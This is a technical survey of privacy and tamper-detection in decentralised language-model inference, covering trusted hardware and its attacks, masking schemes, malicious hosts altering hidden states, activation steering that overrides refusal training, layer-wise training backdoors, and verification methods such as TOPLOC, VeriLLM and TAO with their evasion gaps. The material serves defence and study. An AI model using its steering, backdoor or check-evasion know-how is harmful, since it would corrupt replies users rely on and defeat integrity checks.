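A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. Code inside it works on unencrypted numbers at nearly full speed. The processor encrypts the area's data before writing it to main memory and blocks access by other programs, including the operating system. The machine's administrator should therefore be unable to read the prompt.

Attestation gives the client proof that it is dealing with such an environment and not a program that imitates one. The processor contains a secret signing key that its manufacturer has certified. When the protected program starts, the processor computes a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. The processor signs the hash together with a random number from the client, which prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with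 that of the program it expects. It sends its data only if both checks succeed, and encrypts the data so that only that program can read it.

For language models, the graphics card needs protection as well. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes Nvidia's H100 as the first card with a confidential mode, which isolates all code and data on the chip. The main processor must also provide a protected environment, because it handles the unencrypted text and launches the work on the card.

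Trusted hardware slows a model much less than encryption does. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that trusted hardware added 11.2 to 38.3 percent to the time to the first token in tests on Nvidia's H200 GPU. The overhead was highest for short inputs and fell as inputs grew, because it comes mainly from moving data to and from the GPU rather than from computation. A host in a volunteer chain moves data on and off its GPU for every token, so its overhead may be towards the upper end of that range.

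If every volunteer had this hardware, it would fit well into a Petals-style chain. The client could verify each host before sending anything, the model's output would stay the same, and the chain would need no extra network trips. Attestation would also show that the host runs the right program, which encryption cannot do.

Most volunteers don't have trusted hardware. Nvidia offers confidential mode on data-centre cards such as the H100, H200 and B200, but not on GeForce gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 and 5090. The matching processor features, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, come with server chips. A network that required attestation would exclude nearly all home computers and consist mainly of rented or company-owned servers.

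Even the right hardware offers weak protection against its owner. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on current servers with DDR5 memory. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a memory module and the motherboard and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processors encrypt deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret attestation keys, which let them sign false statements about what a machine was running. This also undermined Nvidia's confidential mode, which depends on the main processor's attestation.

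Another attack from that autumn, Battering RAM, used a device costing about $50 on machines with the older DDR4 memory. The device redirected protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controlled. Intel and AMD regard such physical attacks as outside what their products are meant to prevent.

That position is reasonable for a cloud company with guards and cameras, but a volunteer has the machine at home and can attack it unobserved for as long as necessary. An attacker who steals the machine's key can use it to vouch for fake environments on ordinary machines until the manufacturer revokes the key. In an open network where anyone can freely create new identities, one successful attack could therefore produce many hosts that appear trustworthy.

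### Talaria: a protected machine with an ordinary graphics card

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, which runs the sensitive steps in a protected machine and the computationally intensive matrix multiplications on an unprotected graphics card. It is designed for cloud companies that want to hide their parameters from customers and avoid seeing the customers' text.

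The method resembles secret sharing. To multiply 7 by 3, the protected machine adds a secret mask of 13 and sends 20 to the graphics card, which returns 60. The protected machine subtracts $3 \times 13 = 39$ and gets 21. For a matrix $E$ of hidden states, a mask $M$ and a parameter matrix $W$, the card computes

$(E + M)W = EW + MW$

and the protected machine subtracts $MW$. It then carries out attention, normalisation and the other steps that do not involve the parameters.

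The difficulty is that the protected machine is not supposed to know $W$. Talaria therefore builds each mask from two parts:

$M = M_{\text{pvt}}\, M_{\text{pub}}$

$M_{\text{pub}}$ is fixed and known to the cloud, which computes $R_{\text{pub}} = M_{\text{pub}}W$ once and shares the result. $M_{\text{pvt}}$ is secret and changes for every token. The protected machine can calculate the correction, $MW = M_{\text{pvt}}R_{\text{pub}}$, without $W$. $M_{\text{pub}}$ must have fewer rows, $m$, than the hidden state has coordinates, $d$, so that the client can't work out $W$ from $R_{\text{pub}}$. By default, $m = d/2$.

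Huang and colleagues tested Talaria against three attacks, including the trained classifier of Luo and colleagues and the two-stage search of Qu and colleagues. Talaria reduced the classifier's average accuracy at recovering prompt tokens from 97.6 to 1.3 percent, and results were similar for models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The output was identical to the unprotected model's. With Qwen3-8B and 256 input tokens, the protected machine needed 8.3 GB of memory, while running the whole model inside it took 16.2 GB. Talaria also responded faster than the fully protected model for up to 32 clients, with everything running on a single cloud server.

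These results probably overstate the protection. Because $M_{\text{pub}}$ has fewer rows than columns, there are vectors $v$ for which $M_{\text{pub}}v = 0$, and the cloud can calculate them. For any such vector, the mask disappears:

$(E + M)v = Ev + M_{\text{pvt}}M_{\text{pub}}v = Ev$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $m = 2{,}048$, the cloud obtains 2,048 unmasked numbers for each token. In the first block, the hidden state is the token's normalised embedding, so the cloud could compute these numbers for every vocabulary entry and look up the match, much as the first host in Petals does with plain embeddings.

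Huang and colleagues acknowledge the unmasked directions but consider them harmless in practice, because their classifier recovered only 1.2 percent of tokens from them. But the classifier recovered only 6.4 percent even when the mask covered just 1 percent of the directions and left nearly all the information exposed, which suggests that it was poorly suited to the test. The researchers did not try an exact lookup.

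An open-weight network could fix this because its parameters don't need to be hidden. The protected machine could hold $W$, use masks that cover every direction, and compute $MW$ before the request arrives. Computing $MW$ takes as much arithmetic as the original product, so this makes requests faster without reducing the total work.

The client's own computer could replace the protected machine, which would remove the need for trusted hardware. *Maverick* (2026) divides the work this way, with the client doing the nonlinear steps and checking the server's products. But every matrix product would still have to cross the internet, which would take the 32 seconds per token calculated above for 80 blocks. Talaria avoids this delay only because its two parts are in the same building.

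### The methods compared

The table covers privacy against the hosts. In all four cases, hosts can still see the length and timing of a request.

| Method | What the client has to trust | What else may be visible | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption scheme | Nothing | 1 second to several minutes per token on one to eight cards; more than ten times the memory | Llama-3-8B |
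| Secret sharing | Two servers not to pool their data | Everything, if they do | A second set of servers and many network rounds; 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA in Gupta and colleagues' protocol | Llama 2-70B |
| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer, and the owner not to tamper with the machine | Everything, if someone extracts the keys | 11 to 38 percent more time to the first token on an H200; rules out consumer graphics cards | Qwen3-32B, in Huang and colleagues' comparison |
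| Talaria | The same hardware, and masks that cover only part of each hidden state | Half of each hidden state's directions at the default setting | 8.3 GB of protected memory for Qwen3-8B; about four exchanges per block | Llama3-70B |

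## What can a host do to the output by changing its hidden states?

Even a host that can't read the hidden states can replace them with any numbers. The hosts after it process those numbers as if they were correct, and the client turns the result into text.

### How an alteration spreads

Suppose a malicious host runs the blocks up to number $k$. For position $t$ it should return $h_t^k$, but instead it returns

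$\tilde{h}_t^k = h_t^k + \delta_t$

where $\delta_t$ is the alteration. The next host receives a list of several thousand numbers, and nothing in the list shows whether they are right. To check them, it would need the malicious host's input and blocks. It therefore runs its own blocks, correctly, on the wrong input.

These blocks usually carry the alteration forward, because each one adds its result to its input. If $u_{k+1}$ stands for everything that block $k+1$ calculates, an honest host obtains

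$\tilde{h}_t^{k+1} = h_t^k + \delta_t + u_{k+1}(\tilde{h}_1^k, \ldots, \tilde{h}_t^k)$

When a host alters a hidden state, the change stays in the running sum that later layers add to, unless a later calculation cancels it. Small random changes rarely affect the output much. For example, Petals' compression slightly changes every hidden state it sends, and Borzunov and colleagues saw no noticeable effect on the generated text.

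An alteration can also outlast the moment when the host makes it. Every later block computes a key and a value from the altered hidden state and stores them in its key-value cache. When the model reaches a later position $s$, attention in that block computes

$o_s = \sum_{t=1}^{s} w_{s,t}\, v_t$

where $v_t$ is the value at position $t$ and the weight $w_{s,t}$ depends on the key there. If position 5 has a weight of 0.2, a fifth of the result comes from its altered value, and the altered key may have changed the weight as well. A host could therefore alter one position of the prompt, behave honestly from then on, and still influence every token of the reply.

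When a host alters its hidden states, the caches of earlier hosts stay correct until the alteration changes a token. The client then sends the new token's embedding through the whole chain, and every host stores keys and values for a token that the model would not have chosen. If a reply begins with "Yes" instead of "No", the rest will usually support that answer.

Removing the malicious host does not correct the caches of the hosts after it. The client's stored inputs for those hosts depend on what the malicious host returned, so a replacement for one of them would rebuild the same wrong cache. A client that discovers tampering has to discard the text generated since the first alteration and recompute the later hosts' caches from correct hidden states.

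A host's control over the output depends on its place in the chain. The last host has the most direct control, because the client picks the next token from what that host returns. The first host determines which prompt the rest of the chain processes, so it can make the model answer a question the client never asked. A host in the middle influences the output only through the blocks after it, but if the model is open-weight, the host's operator can study how those blocks respond to changes in the hidden states.

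### Accidents, savings and sabotage

Wang and colleagues expect faulty, rational and malicious participants in an open network. Faulty hosts deviate by accident, rational ones because it pays, and malicious ones to affect somebody else. The main types of deviation are:

| What the host does | Likely reason | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes or miscalculates | Accident | No reply, or errors anywhere in it |
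| Skips blocks, or returns old or invented hidden states | Saving electricity, or collecting payment without the work | Anything from a slightly worse reply to nonsense |
| Runs compressed or smaller layers | Fitting more blocks into the same memory | A fluent reply, often of lower quality |
| Delays results or ends replies early | Overload or sabotage | A slow or incomplete reply |
| Steers the content | Profit, propaganda or theft | A fluent reply that serves someone else |

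Crashes are normal on a volunteer network and mostly cause delays. In Nair and Saini's design, a crashed machine loses its key-value cache, but the network can still process the request correctly without the cache, only more slowly. A host that keeps running but miscalculates does more harm, because the client gets no error message and the wrong values enter the later caches.

*VeriLLM* (2025), which proposes a way to check decentralised inference, lists several ways a host could deliberately save computation: running a smaller or compressed model, stopping early, and reusing or inventing hidden states. Hosts have more reason to do this if they are paid, since an unpaid volunteer can save more electricity by switching the machine off. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), a later paper on Petals, proposes reward points that hosts could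 spend on faster service for their own requests, which would strengthen that incentive.

A host can skip some of its blocks without turning the output into nonsense. Each block adds to its input, so leaving one out still gives a vector that the next host can use. A host that runs seven of its eight blocks saves about an eighth of its computation, and the reply may not get noticeably worse.

A company that runs a whole model can substitute a smaller one more easily than a host in a chain can. Smaller models usually have hidden states with fewer coordinates, so their layers do not fit between those of a larger model. A host can more easily compress the correct layers than substitute a smaller model's. Storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 lets it hold about twice as many layers and perhaps earn twice as much.

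Borzunov and colleagues' measurements suggest that few clients would notice if a host stored its parameters in 8 bits instead of 16. BLOOM averaged 70.3 percent on three benchmarks at 8 bits and 70.1 percent at 16, while OPT-175B fell from 75.3 percent at 16 bits to 74.9 percent at 8. Petals uses this compression openly. It saves memory, but single requests ran about 5 percent slower. A host that secretly compressed its layers much further would save more memory, probably with a greater loss of quality, and its hidden states would still be the right size.

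There is little evidence from real networks. Singh, Virga and colleagues (2025) name model substitution as a way to cheat on Inference.net, a network of up to 10,000 graphics cards that anyone with a card can join. They had 18 months of experience with the network, so their concern deserves some weight, but it does not show how often operators cheat.

Delay is easier to notice, and one slow host can cause it. Two extra seconds per token add almost 17 minutes to a 500-token reply. A host can also cut replies short while appearing to do its work. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026) describes laboratory experiments in which changes no larger than the normal numerical differences between machines made models end their replies immediately or almost immediately. Cihangiroglu and Nocera address malicious hosts more generally in *Integrity of peer-to-peer distributed LLM inference under malicious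 nodes* (July 2026).

### Steering what the model writes

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states while it runs, without changing the prompt or the parameters. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strengthened an internal pattern associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When someone asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The later layers had turned a change in the middle of the model into a fluent and almost sensible answer.

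Changing hidden states can also override a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *Activation Surgery* (2026) reports that rewriting the hidden states of Llama-4-Scout produced usable answers to 32.8 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. The prompt showed no sign of the change. The experimenters could rewrite one layer after another throughout the model, while a host controls only its own blocks, so this figure does not estimate what a single host can achieve.

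Research on training gives more direct evidence about a single stage. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* studies machines that train a model together, each holding one group of layers. An attacker who controlled one middle stage planted a hidden behaviour in the whole model. When a trigger word appeared in the prompt, the model's measured alignment fell from 80 to 6 percent. The attack still succeeded in 60 percent of cases after further safety training. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary by the same team, calls this the first such attack on training split by layers.

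That attacker changed the model's parameters, and the change remained after training. A host that only runs a model can affect only the requests it receives, but it can decide separately for each one whether to interfere. If its operator can reconstruct prompts, the host could tamper only with answers to questions about a particular company, for example. Poor privacy therefore makes tampering harder to discover, because the client's test questions may never cover the subject that interests the attacker.

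There appears to be no documented case of a volunteer host steering replies in this way. The closest incidents involve other parts of the supply chain. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of 3.27 million public model repositories that found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. The main campaign hid a program for controlling Windows computers inside the model files. It later changed the template that the software wraps around each prompt, so that the model printed a command for unpacking the program. The download count does not measure how many people ran that command, but the campaign is evidence that someone was willing to manipulate a model's output to take over computers.

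In a second incident, this one concerning privacy, Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. The secrets had leaked, but this is not evidence that anyone altered replies. The lack of known cases on volunteer networks is only slightly reassuring, since these networks are small and their clients have few ways to catch a careful attacker.

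### How likely is a malicious host in the chain?

If each host is malicious with probability $p$, independently of the others, a chain of $n$ hosts contains at least one malicious host with probability

$1 - (1 - p)^n$

With $p = 5\%$ and ten hosts, the chance that at least one host could tamper with a reply is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. Reducing this to 5 percent would require each host to be honest with a probability of about 99.5 percent. The chance that a host does tamper with a given reply is lower if malicious hosts interfere with only a few requests.

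Hosts may not be independent, because several may have the same owner. If each of the ten positions in a chain has a 5 percent chance of being malicious, the chance of meeting at least one malicious host is between 5 and 50 percent. It is 5 percent if malicious hosts always appear together, so that either all ten are malicious or none are, but the attacker then controls every host in an affected chain. If no chain ever contains more than one malicious host, the chance is ten times 5 percent, or 50 percent.

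That 5 percent may be wrong for a particular client, because clients choose hosts by speed. An attacker who owns 5 percent of the network but has fast machines in one region might be chosen 30 percent of the time there. Clients in that region would then have a 97 percent chance of getting at least one malicious host in a chain of ten, even if the choices were independent. Hosts in Petals also measure and announce their own throughput, and new volunteers use these figures to decide which blocks to run, so false figures could change which hosts are available for each part of the model.

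Accidental errors can cluster too. A faulty software update may affect many hosts on the same day, and machines with the same fault may return the same wrong result. Paying hosts could also lead many of them to cheat in the same way, because a method that works for one operator will attract others.

### What the client can notice

A client working alone can detect a missing reply, a long delay, a vector of the wrong size or an invalid number such as infinity. The user may also notice gibberish, endless repetition or a sentence that stops halfway. Since the Petals client computes the token probabilities itself, it can see when they are spread over unusually many tokens, although a difficult question has the same effect. The client gets no such warning when the output gives a wrong dosage, omits a caution or includes a recommendation that someone paid for.

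Fluent text says little about whether the hosts computed correctly. The honest blocks after a malicious host still tend to produce good sentences, and a compressed model can write well too. Suppose that 99 percent of replies from honest chains read well, and so do 95 percent of replies from chains with a malicious host. If the chance of a malicious host was 40 percent beforehand, then after a reply that reads well it is

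$\frac{0.40 \times 0.95}{0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.99} \approx 0.39$

The good prose has reduced the client's suspicion by one percentage point. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about commercial routing services, which might secretly substitute another model to save money. It says that judging a model from its output is unreliable, even when the responses are good.

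A wrong answer does not prove tampering, because models make mistakes even when every host is honest. Two correct runs of the same prompt can also produce different replies if the client samples tokens at random. Comparing hidden states avoids this problem, but honest hosts produce slightly different numbers, so the client has to decide how much difference to accept.

Mistakes are more dangerous when software acts on the reply. A person can question or check an answer, but an agent may run a command as soon as the model writes it. One changed token in a file path could delete the wrong folder, and a small change to a program could create a security hole. The agent also puts the results of each action into its next prompt, so one alteration can affect many later steps that nobody reads.

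People are already combining agents with shared computers. Iroh's *Buzz*, from September 2026, describes a workspace that the payments company Block is building, in which agents write patches, review code and run workflows. The workspace uses Mesh LLM, whose contributor i386 had said that the project had no good answer to poisoned activations. Buzz is meant for the computers of one community, whose members may have good reason to trust each other. On a public network, a user who lets an agent run commands without approval lets every host in the chain try to influence those commands. Attackers have already used model files to hijack coding agents, in the second campaign that Düzgün describes.

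## Can a client tell a wrong hidden state from ordinary rounding error?

The obvious way to check a host is to run its blocks again on the same input and compare the outputs, which is called replay. A difference doesn't prove that something went wrong, because honest computers can return different results. A computer rounds after each addition, so the total depends on the order in which it adds the numbers.

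Language models often use bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even numbers, so adding 256, 1 and 1 can give two different answers:

$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$

In the first sum, the computer rounds 257 down to 256 twice. Graphics cards usually add in a more precise format, which reduces such differences but does not remove them.

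Most coordinates of a hidden state come from sums with thousands of terms. A graphics card divides each sum among many small processors in a way that depends on the type of card, the software and how many other requests the card is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose the most probable token.

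### How much difference to accept

A checker therefore needs a measure of how far apart two results are. If $h$ is the hidden state from the replay and $h'$ the one that the host returned, their relative distance is

$d(h, h') = \frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$

For $h = (3, 4)$ and $h' = (3, 4.05)$, the difference has length 0.05 and $h$ has length 5, so the relative distance is 1 percent. Dividing by the length of $h$ makes distances comparable across blocks, because hidden states get longer as they pass through the model.

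The checker accepts the result if $d \leq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance. This can go wrong in two ways:

$\text{false alarms} = P(d > \tau \mid \text{honest}), \qquad \text{missed cheating} = P(d \leq \tau \mid \text{dishonest})$

A higher tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more cheating go undetected. Developers can measure false alarms by running honest hosts on many kinds of hardware. Undetected cheating is harder to measure because it depends on what the host does. A host that compresses its parameters to save memory doesn't control the size of the resulting error, while a malicious host can keep its error within the tolerance.

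### Why checking costs less than generating

Most decoding time goes to reading memory, because the graphics card has to reread all the host's parameters for each new token.

A checker already has the tokens and the hidden states that the host received, so it can process all 500 positions in one pass, as in prefill, and read the parameters only once. Each position still uses only the positions before it, so the results are the same apart from rounding. The checker does about as many multiplications as the host did, but its card spends far less time waiting for memory. It also avoids the 500 trips through the network.

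Estimates of how much faster it is to check text than to generate it vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues say that processing known text is often three to five times as fast as generating it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times as fast as generation. Part of the gap may come from how busy the machines are. A server that generates text for many users at once already shares each read of the model's weights among them, so a volunteer host with a single client gains more from processing known text all at once.

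### TOPLOC: comparing the largest values

Storing every hidden state for a later check takes a lot of space, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores only a fingerprint of the largest values, which rounding affects least. A computer stores a number as a mantissa multiplied by a power of two, so 6 becomes $1.5 \times 2^2$, with an exponent of 2. A value close to zero often results from two large numbers that almost cancel, and a slight change in either can give it a completely different exponent. In 2,000 test queries, 99.5 percent of the 128 largest values kept the same exponent on recomputation, compared with 91.5 percent of all 4,096 values.

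Once every 32 tokens, the host takes the hidden state after the last block and finds the 128 coordinates with the largest absolute values. It then computes a polynomial $P$, using whole-number arithmetic with remainders, such that

$P(i_j) = v_j \quad \text{for } j = 1, \ldots, 128$

where $i_j$ is the position of a coordinate and $v_j$ its value. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and the complete fingerprint takes 258 bytes. A plain list of positions and values would take 768 bytes, and the full hidden states of 32 tokens would take 262 KB.

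The checker runs the model on the whole text in one pass, finds its own 128 largest coordinates and evaluates $P$ at their positions. If a position was also on the host's list, the polynomial returns the host's value. Otherwise it returns an essentially arbitrary number, which will usually have the wrong exponent. The checker rejects the result if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the remaining values differ by more than 10 units on average or more than 8 at the median.

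Honest runs had at most 28 wrong exponents across different graphics cards and attention programs. Running a different model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed cheating, but they chose the thresholds after seeing these measurements, so the gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence than the lack of detection errors. On Llama-2-13B, the host took 0.26 milliseconds per token to make the fingerprint, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

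TOPLOC is less reliable at detecting small changes. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slight changes to a model's parameters to be much harder to detect. They also warn that a client could search for unusual prompts that make an honest host fail the check, which would matter if hosts lost money for failing.

A company that runs a whole model can also fool TOPLOC by writing the reply with a small model, then running the large one over the finished text in a single pass to produce valid fingerprints. This would not work in Petals, where the client chooses each token from the hidden states it receives.

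A fingerprint of the last hidden state can show that some host in the chain made an error, but not which one. If every host supplied a fingerprint of its own output, a checker could test each group of blocks separately. The thresholds would need to be recalibrated, because Ong and colleagues set them for the last layer.

### Activation-DiFR: random projections

TOPLOC ignores 3,968 of the 4,096 values in a hidden state. Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR combines all of them into a few numbers. The host and the checker use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $R$, with $k$ rows and $D$ columns, where $D$ is the length of the hidden state. The rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The host sends

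$f = Rh'$

which consists of $k$ weighted sums of all the coordinates. The checker recomputes the hidden state $h$ in one parallel pass and measures $\lVert f - Rh \rVert$.

This works because a random projection shrinks all differences by about the same factor. On average,

$\lVert R(h' - h) \rVert^2 = \frac{k}{D} \lVert h' - h \rVert^2$

With $D = 4{,}096$ and $k = 8$, distances shrink by a factor of about 23, whether they come from rounding or cheating. The checker averages the distance over several tokens and compares it with a threshold based on honest runs.

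Karvonen and colleagues measured how well the scores separate honest hosts from dishonest ones, allowing at most 1 percent false alarms. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model compressed to 4 bits, Activation-DiFR scored above 0.999 after two tokens. A host that compresses only its key-value cache to 8 bits is harder to catch. On Llama-3.1-8B, a score of 0.999 took 0.31 bytes per token, half of what TOPLOC needed. The average is below one byte because the host sends fingerprints for only some tokens.

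The same test was much harder on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the host used an A100 card and the checker used an H200. Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, and TOPLOC needed 32. Honest results vary more with this model because it sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and the other requests a card is handling can affect which ones.

Software can affect an honest server's results as much as hardware. In a related test that compares tokens instead of hidden states, an honest machine running that model with a different program deviated about as much as one with a compressed cache. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main results. A public network would have to either ban such a program or accept a tolerance that also lets compressed caches through.

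Both kinds of fingerprint work best against a host that is trying to save work. A malicious host could make changes that the fingerprint doesn't detect. If it knows $R$ in advance and $k = 8$, it can alter a hidden state in 4,088 independent directions without changing the fingerprint. The client could prevent this by choosing the seed only after the host has sent its hidden states. It should also compute the fingerprint from the hidden states that the next host received. Otherwise, a host could submit the fingerprint of a correct result and pass a different result to the next host.

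### VeriLLM: comparing each host's output

*VeriLLM* suits a chain better because it checks each group of blocks separately. A coordinator stores every hidden state that passes between hosts, and each host signs a hash of its output. After the reply is complete, other hosts with the same blocks receive the recorded inputs, process all positions in one pass and compare their outputs with the original ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 coordinates, storing them in 16-bit format takes about 7 KB per token at each boundary between hosts.

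A result passes if it meets four conditions:

- Fewer than 5 percent of the exponents differ.
- Where the exponents agree, more than 80 percent of the mantissas differ only slightly.
- Where the exponents differ, more than 75 percent of the mantissas differ a lot.
- The mean difference is between −0.01 and 0.01.

The third condition makes sense, though it looks backwards, because rounding can push a value across a power of two, which changes the exponent by one and makes the mantissa jump. For example, 1.99 and 2.01 are almost equal, but a computer stores them as $1.99 \times 2^0$ and $1.005 \times 2^1$.

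In one comparison between a Mac and an Nvidia card, about 30 of 1,024 exponents differed. When the Nvidia card ran a compressed version of the model, about 170 differed. *VeriLLM* also reports what happens when only the first condition changes:

| Share of exponents that may differ | False alarms | Missed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% | 0.03% |
| 3% | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| 5% (chosen) | 1.9% | 0.15% |
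| 10% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

A false-alarm rate of 1.9 percent is high for a long chain. If a client checked all ten hosts in an honest chain, and the errors were independent, it would get at least one false alarm in 17 percent of requests. If one result in 1,000 were dishonest, only about 5 percent of alarms would be correct. An alarm therefore justifies another check but not, by itself, a penalty. The missed-cheating figures come from tests with compressed models and with checkers that skipped their work, so they do not measure how often a carefully chosen alteration would pass.

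*VeriLLM* estimates that verification takes about 1 percent as much work as inference, but it gets this figure by dividing the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and reply, which doesn't measure work. For the paper's own test request, with 512 prompt tokens and 128 reply tokens, that ratio would be 80 percent. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 0.78 percent, but its timings are 33 milliseconds of checking for 1,278 milliseconds of inference, or 2.6 percent. Recording the results on a blockchain took another 15 milliseconds. These are elapsed times with the checkers working in parallel, so the total work is greater and rises with each added checker.

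### TAO: narrowing a dispute to one operation

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, set tolerances for single operations, such as one matrix product or one softmax. They use two kinds of limit. The theoretical limit follows from the rules of rounding. If a computer adds $n$ numbers one after another and gets $\hat{s}$ instead of the exact sum $s$, then

$|\hat{s} - s| \leq \gamma_{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1 - ku}$

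where $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 terms, the limit is about 0.024 percent of the sum of the absolute values. Rounding errors partly cancel, so a limit that holds with a probability of at least 99.93 percent is about 16 times lower.

Yao and colleagues set the measured limit by running 50 inputs per model on four types of graphics card. For each operation, they recorded the distribution of differences between cards, took the largest values and tripled them. In language models, the measured errors were still 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

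Before anyone uses the model, its owner publishes hashes of the parameters and the list of operations, along with the measured limits. A host then runs the model and publishes a hash that commits it to the result. Anyone with enough hardware can rerun the computation and challenge the host's result if it differs from their own by more than the limits allow.

In a dispute, the host divides the computation into consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger reruns the slices and picks the first one where the host's output is too far from its own. The host divides that slice again, and they repeat this until they agree on the input to a single operation but disagree on its output. If the host's output is outside the theoretical limit, the host loses immediately. If it is inside, a small committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output meets the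 measured limit. This vote is reliable only if most members are honest.

For Qwen3-8B, repeatedly halving the disputed computation took 13 steps. Across four models, the challenger's work during a dispute required as much computation as 0.39 to 1.24 ordinary passes through the model, not counting the rerun that revealed the problem. On the smaller BERT-large, dividing the computation into 12 parts each time instead of two reduced the number of rounds from about 11 to three.

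Yao and colleagues found no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent. They also tried to change the models' outputs without exceeding the limits. None of these attacks succeeded against the measured limits, even after the researchers loosened those limits threefold. On Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4 percent of attacks succeeded against the probabilistic limit and up to 12.6 percent against the strict worst-case limit.

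These tests used 32-bit arithmetic. Volunteers usually run models in 16 bits or fewer, which makes rounding errors much larger. New cards and software also need fresh measurements, because an honest host might otherwise exceed the published limits. For replies of many tokens, Yao and colleagues propose finding the first wrong token before searching for the operation, but they did not test this.

### SVIP: a secret test for the whole model

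SVIP, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses a different problem, in which a company advertises one model and secretly runs another. As Ong and colleagues describe it, a trusted party trains a small extra model that turns the final hidden states into a label. The client can derive the same label from its own input without rerunning the language model. A different language model should produce hidden states that give the wrong label. The calculation includes a secret vector, which the scheme replaces regularly so that the company cannot learn to forge the labels.

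An SVIP check took 5.6 milliseconds, compared with 81 for TOPLOC, but SVIP raised false alarms in 3 percent of cases and missed 4.41 percent of substitutions. It also needs about 20 KB of data per token, while TOPLOC needs eight bytes. Ong and colleagues point out that a provider might obtain the secret by posing as a client, which is easy on an open network. SVIP tests the output of the whole model, so it could not identify which host in a chain was responsible. It would also accept a small alteration that leaves the label unchanged.

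### When small errors do not stay small

Checking one host limits the error that host adds, but not how much later blocks enlarge it. If every block enlarged a difference by 10 percent, the difference would grow about 300-fold over 60 blocks. Ordinary rounding errors do not seem to grow like this. Yao and colleagues found that average differences between cards stayed roughly constant through the models they tested, apart from local spikes.

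The same may not hold for deliberate errors. In *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, Zamir proved that errors small enough to be accepted at each layer can still produce a large error in the final output. *The Blind Spots of Detection* reports that deviations within normal hardware variation can ruin a model's answers while existing checks miss them or attribute them to an honest host. TAO's perfect record against its developers' own attacks therefore does not establish that its limits are safe.

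### Replaying the input that the host received

The risk of blaming an honest host depends partly on what the checker compares. Suppose the second of four hosts alters its output and the third does its work correctly. A checker that runs the whole model from the original prompt will find that the third host's output is also wrong, and may blame the third host if the error was too small to notice in the second host's output.

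The checker should instead start from the hidden states that the host received. Let $\hat{h}_{i-1}$ be the input that host $i$ received, $\hat{h}_i$ the output it sent and $G_i$ the calculation that its blocks should perform. The test is then

$d(G_i(\hat{h}_{i-1}), \hat{h}_i) \leq \tau$

Apart from ordinary false alarms, an honest host passes this test whatever happened earlier in the chain. *VeriLLM* works this way, and TAO ends up with the same kind of check at the end of a dispute, when both sides agree on the input. The sender and the receiver should both sign a hash of each transfer, so that neither can later claim the data was different. A Petals client stores everything it sends to each host, so it has most of the record needed for a replay.

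This makes it easier to assign blame, but a host can still make harmful changes within the tolerance. To catch those, the client also needs to check the final answer. A checker with the whole model can run the client's tokens through it in one pass and see whether the model would have produced the same ones. If the client sampled at random, the checker needs the same random numbers, which the client can supply.

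Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR and found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The rest should mostly be close calls, where a small rounding difference is enough to change which token is chosen. If the checker's model scores another token much higher than the one in the reply, the client has good reason to reject the reply, even if every host passed its own test.

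### Making honest computers agree

The most thorough remedy is to eliminate the rounding differences. If honest hosts returned exactly the same bits, the tolerance could be zero, and the checker could detect any alteration, however small, just by comparing hashes.

A client can already tell a wrong hidden state from rounding error if its hardware is identical to the server's. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by He and Thinking Machines Lab on programs that add numbers in the same order however many requests a card is processing. With these programs, the same model, software and type of card always produce identical results. A fast check also requires that processing all the tokens in parallel give exactly the same result as generating them one at a time. Otherwise, the checker has to repeat the slower token-by-token computation.

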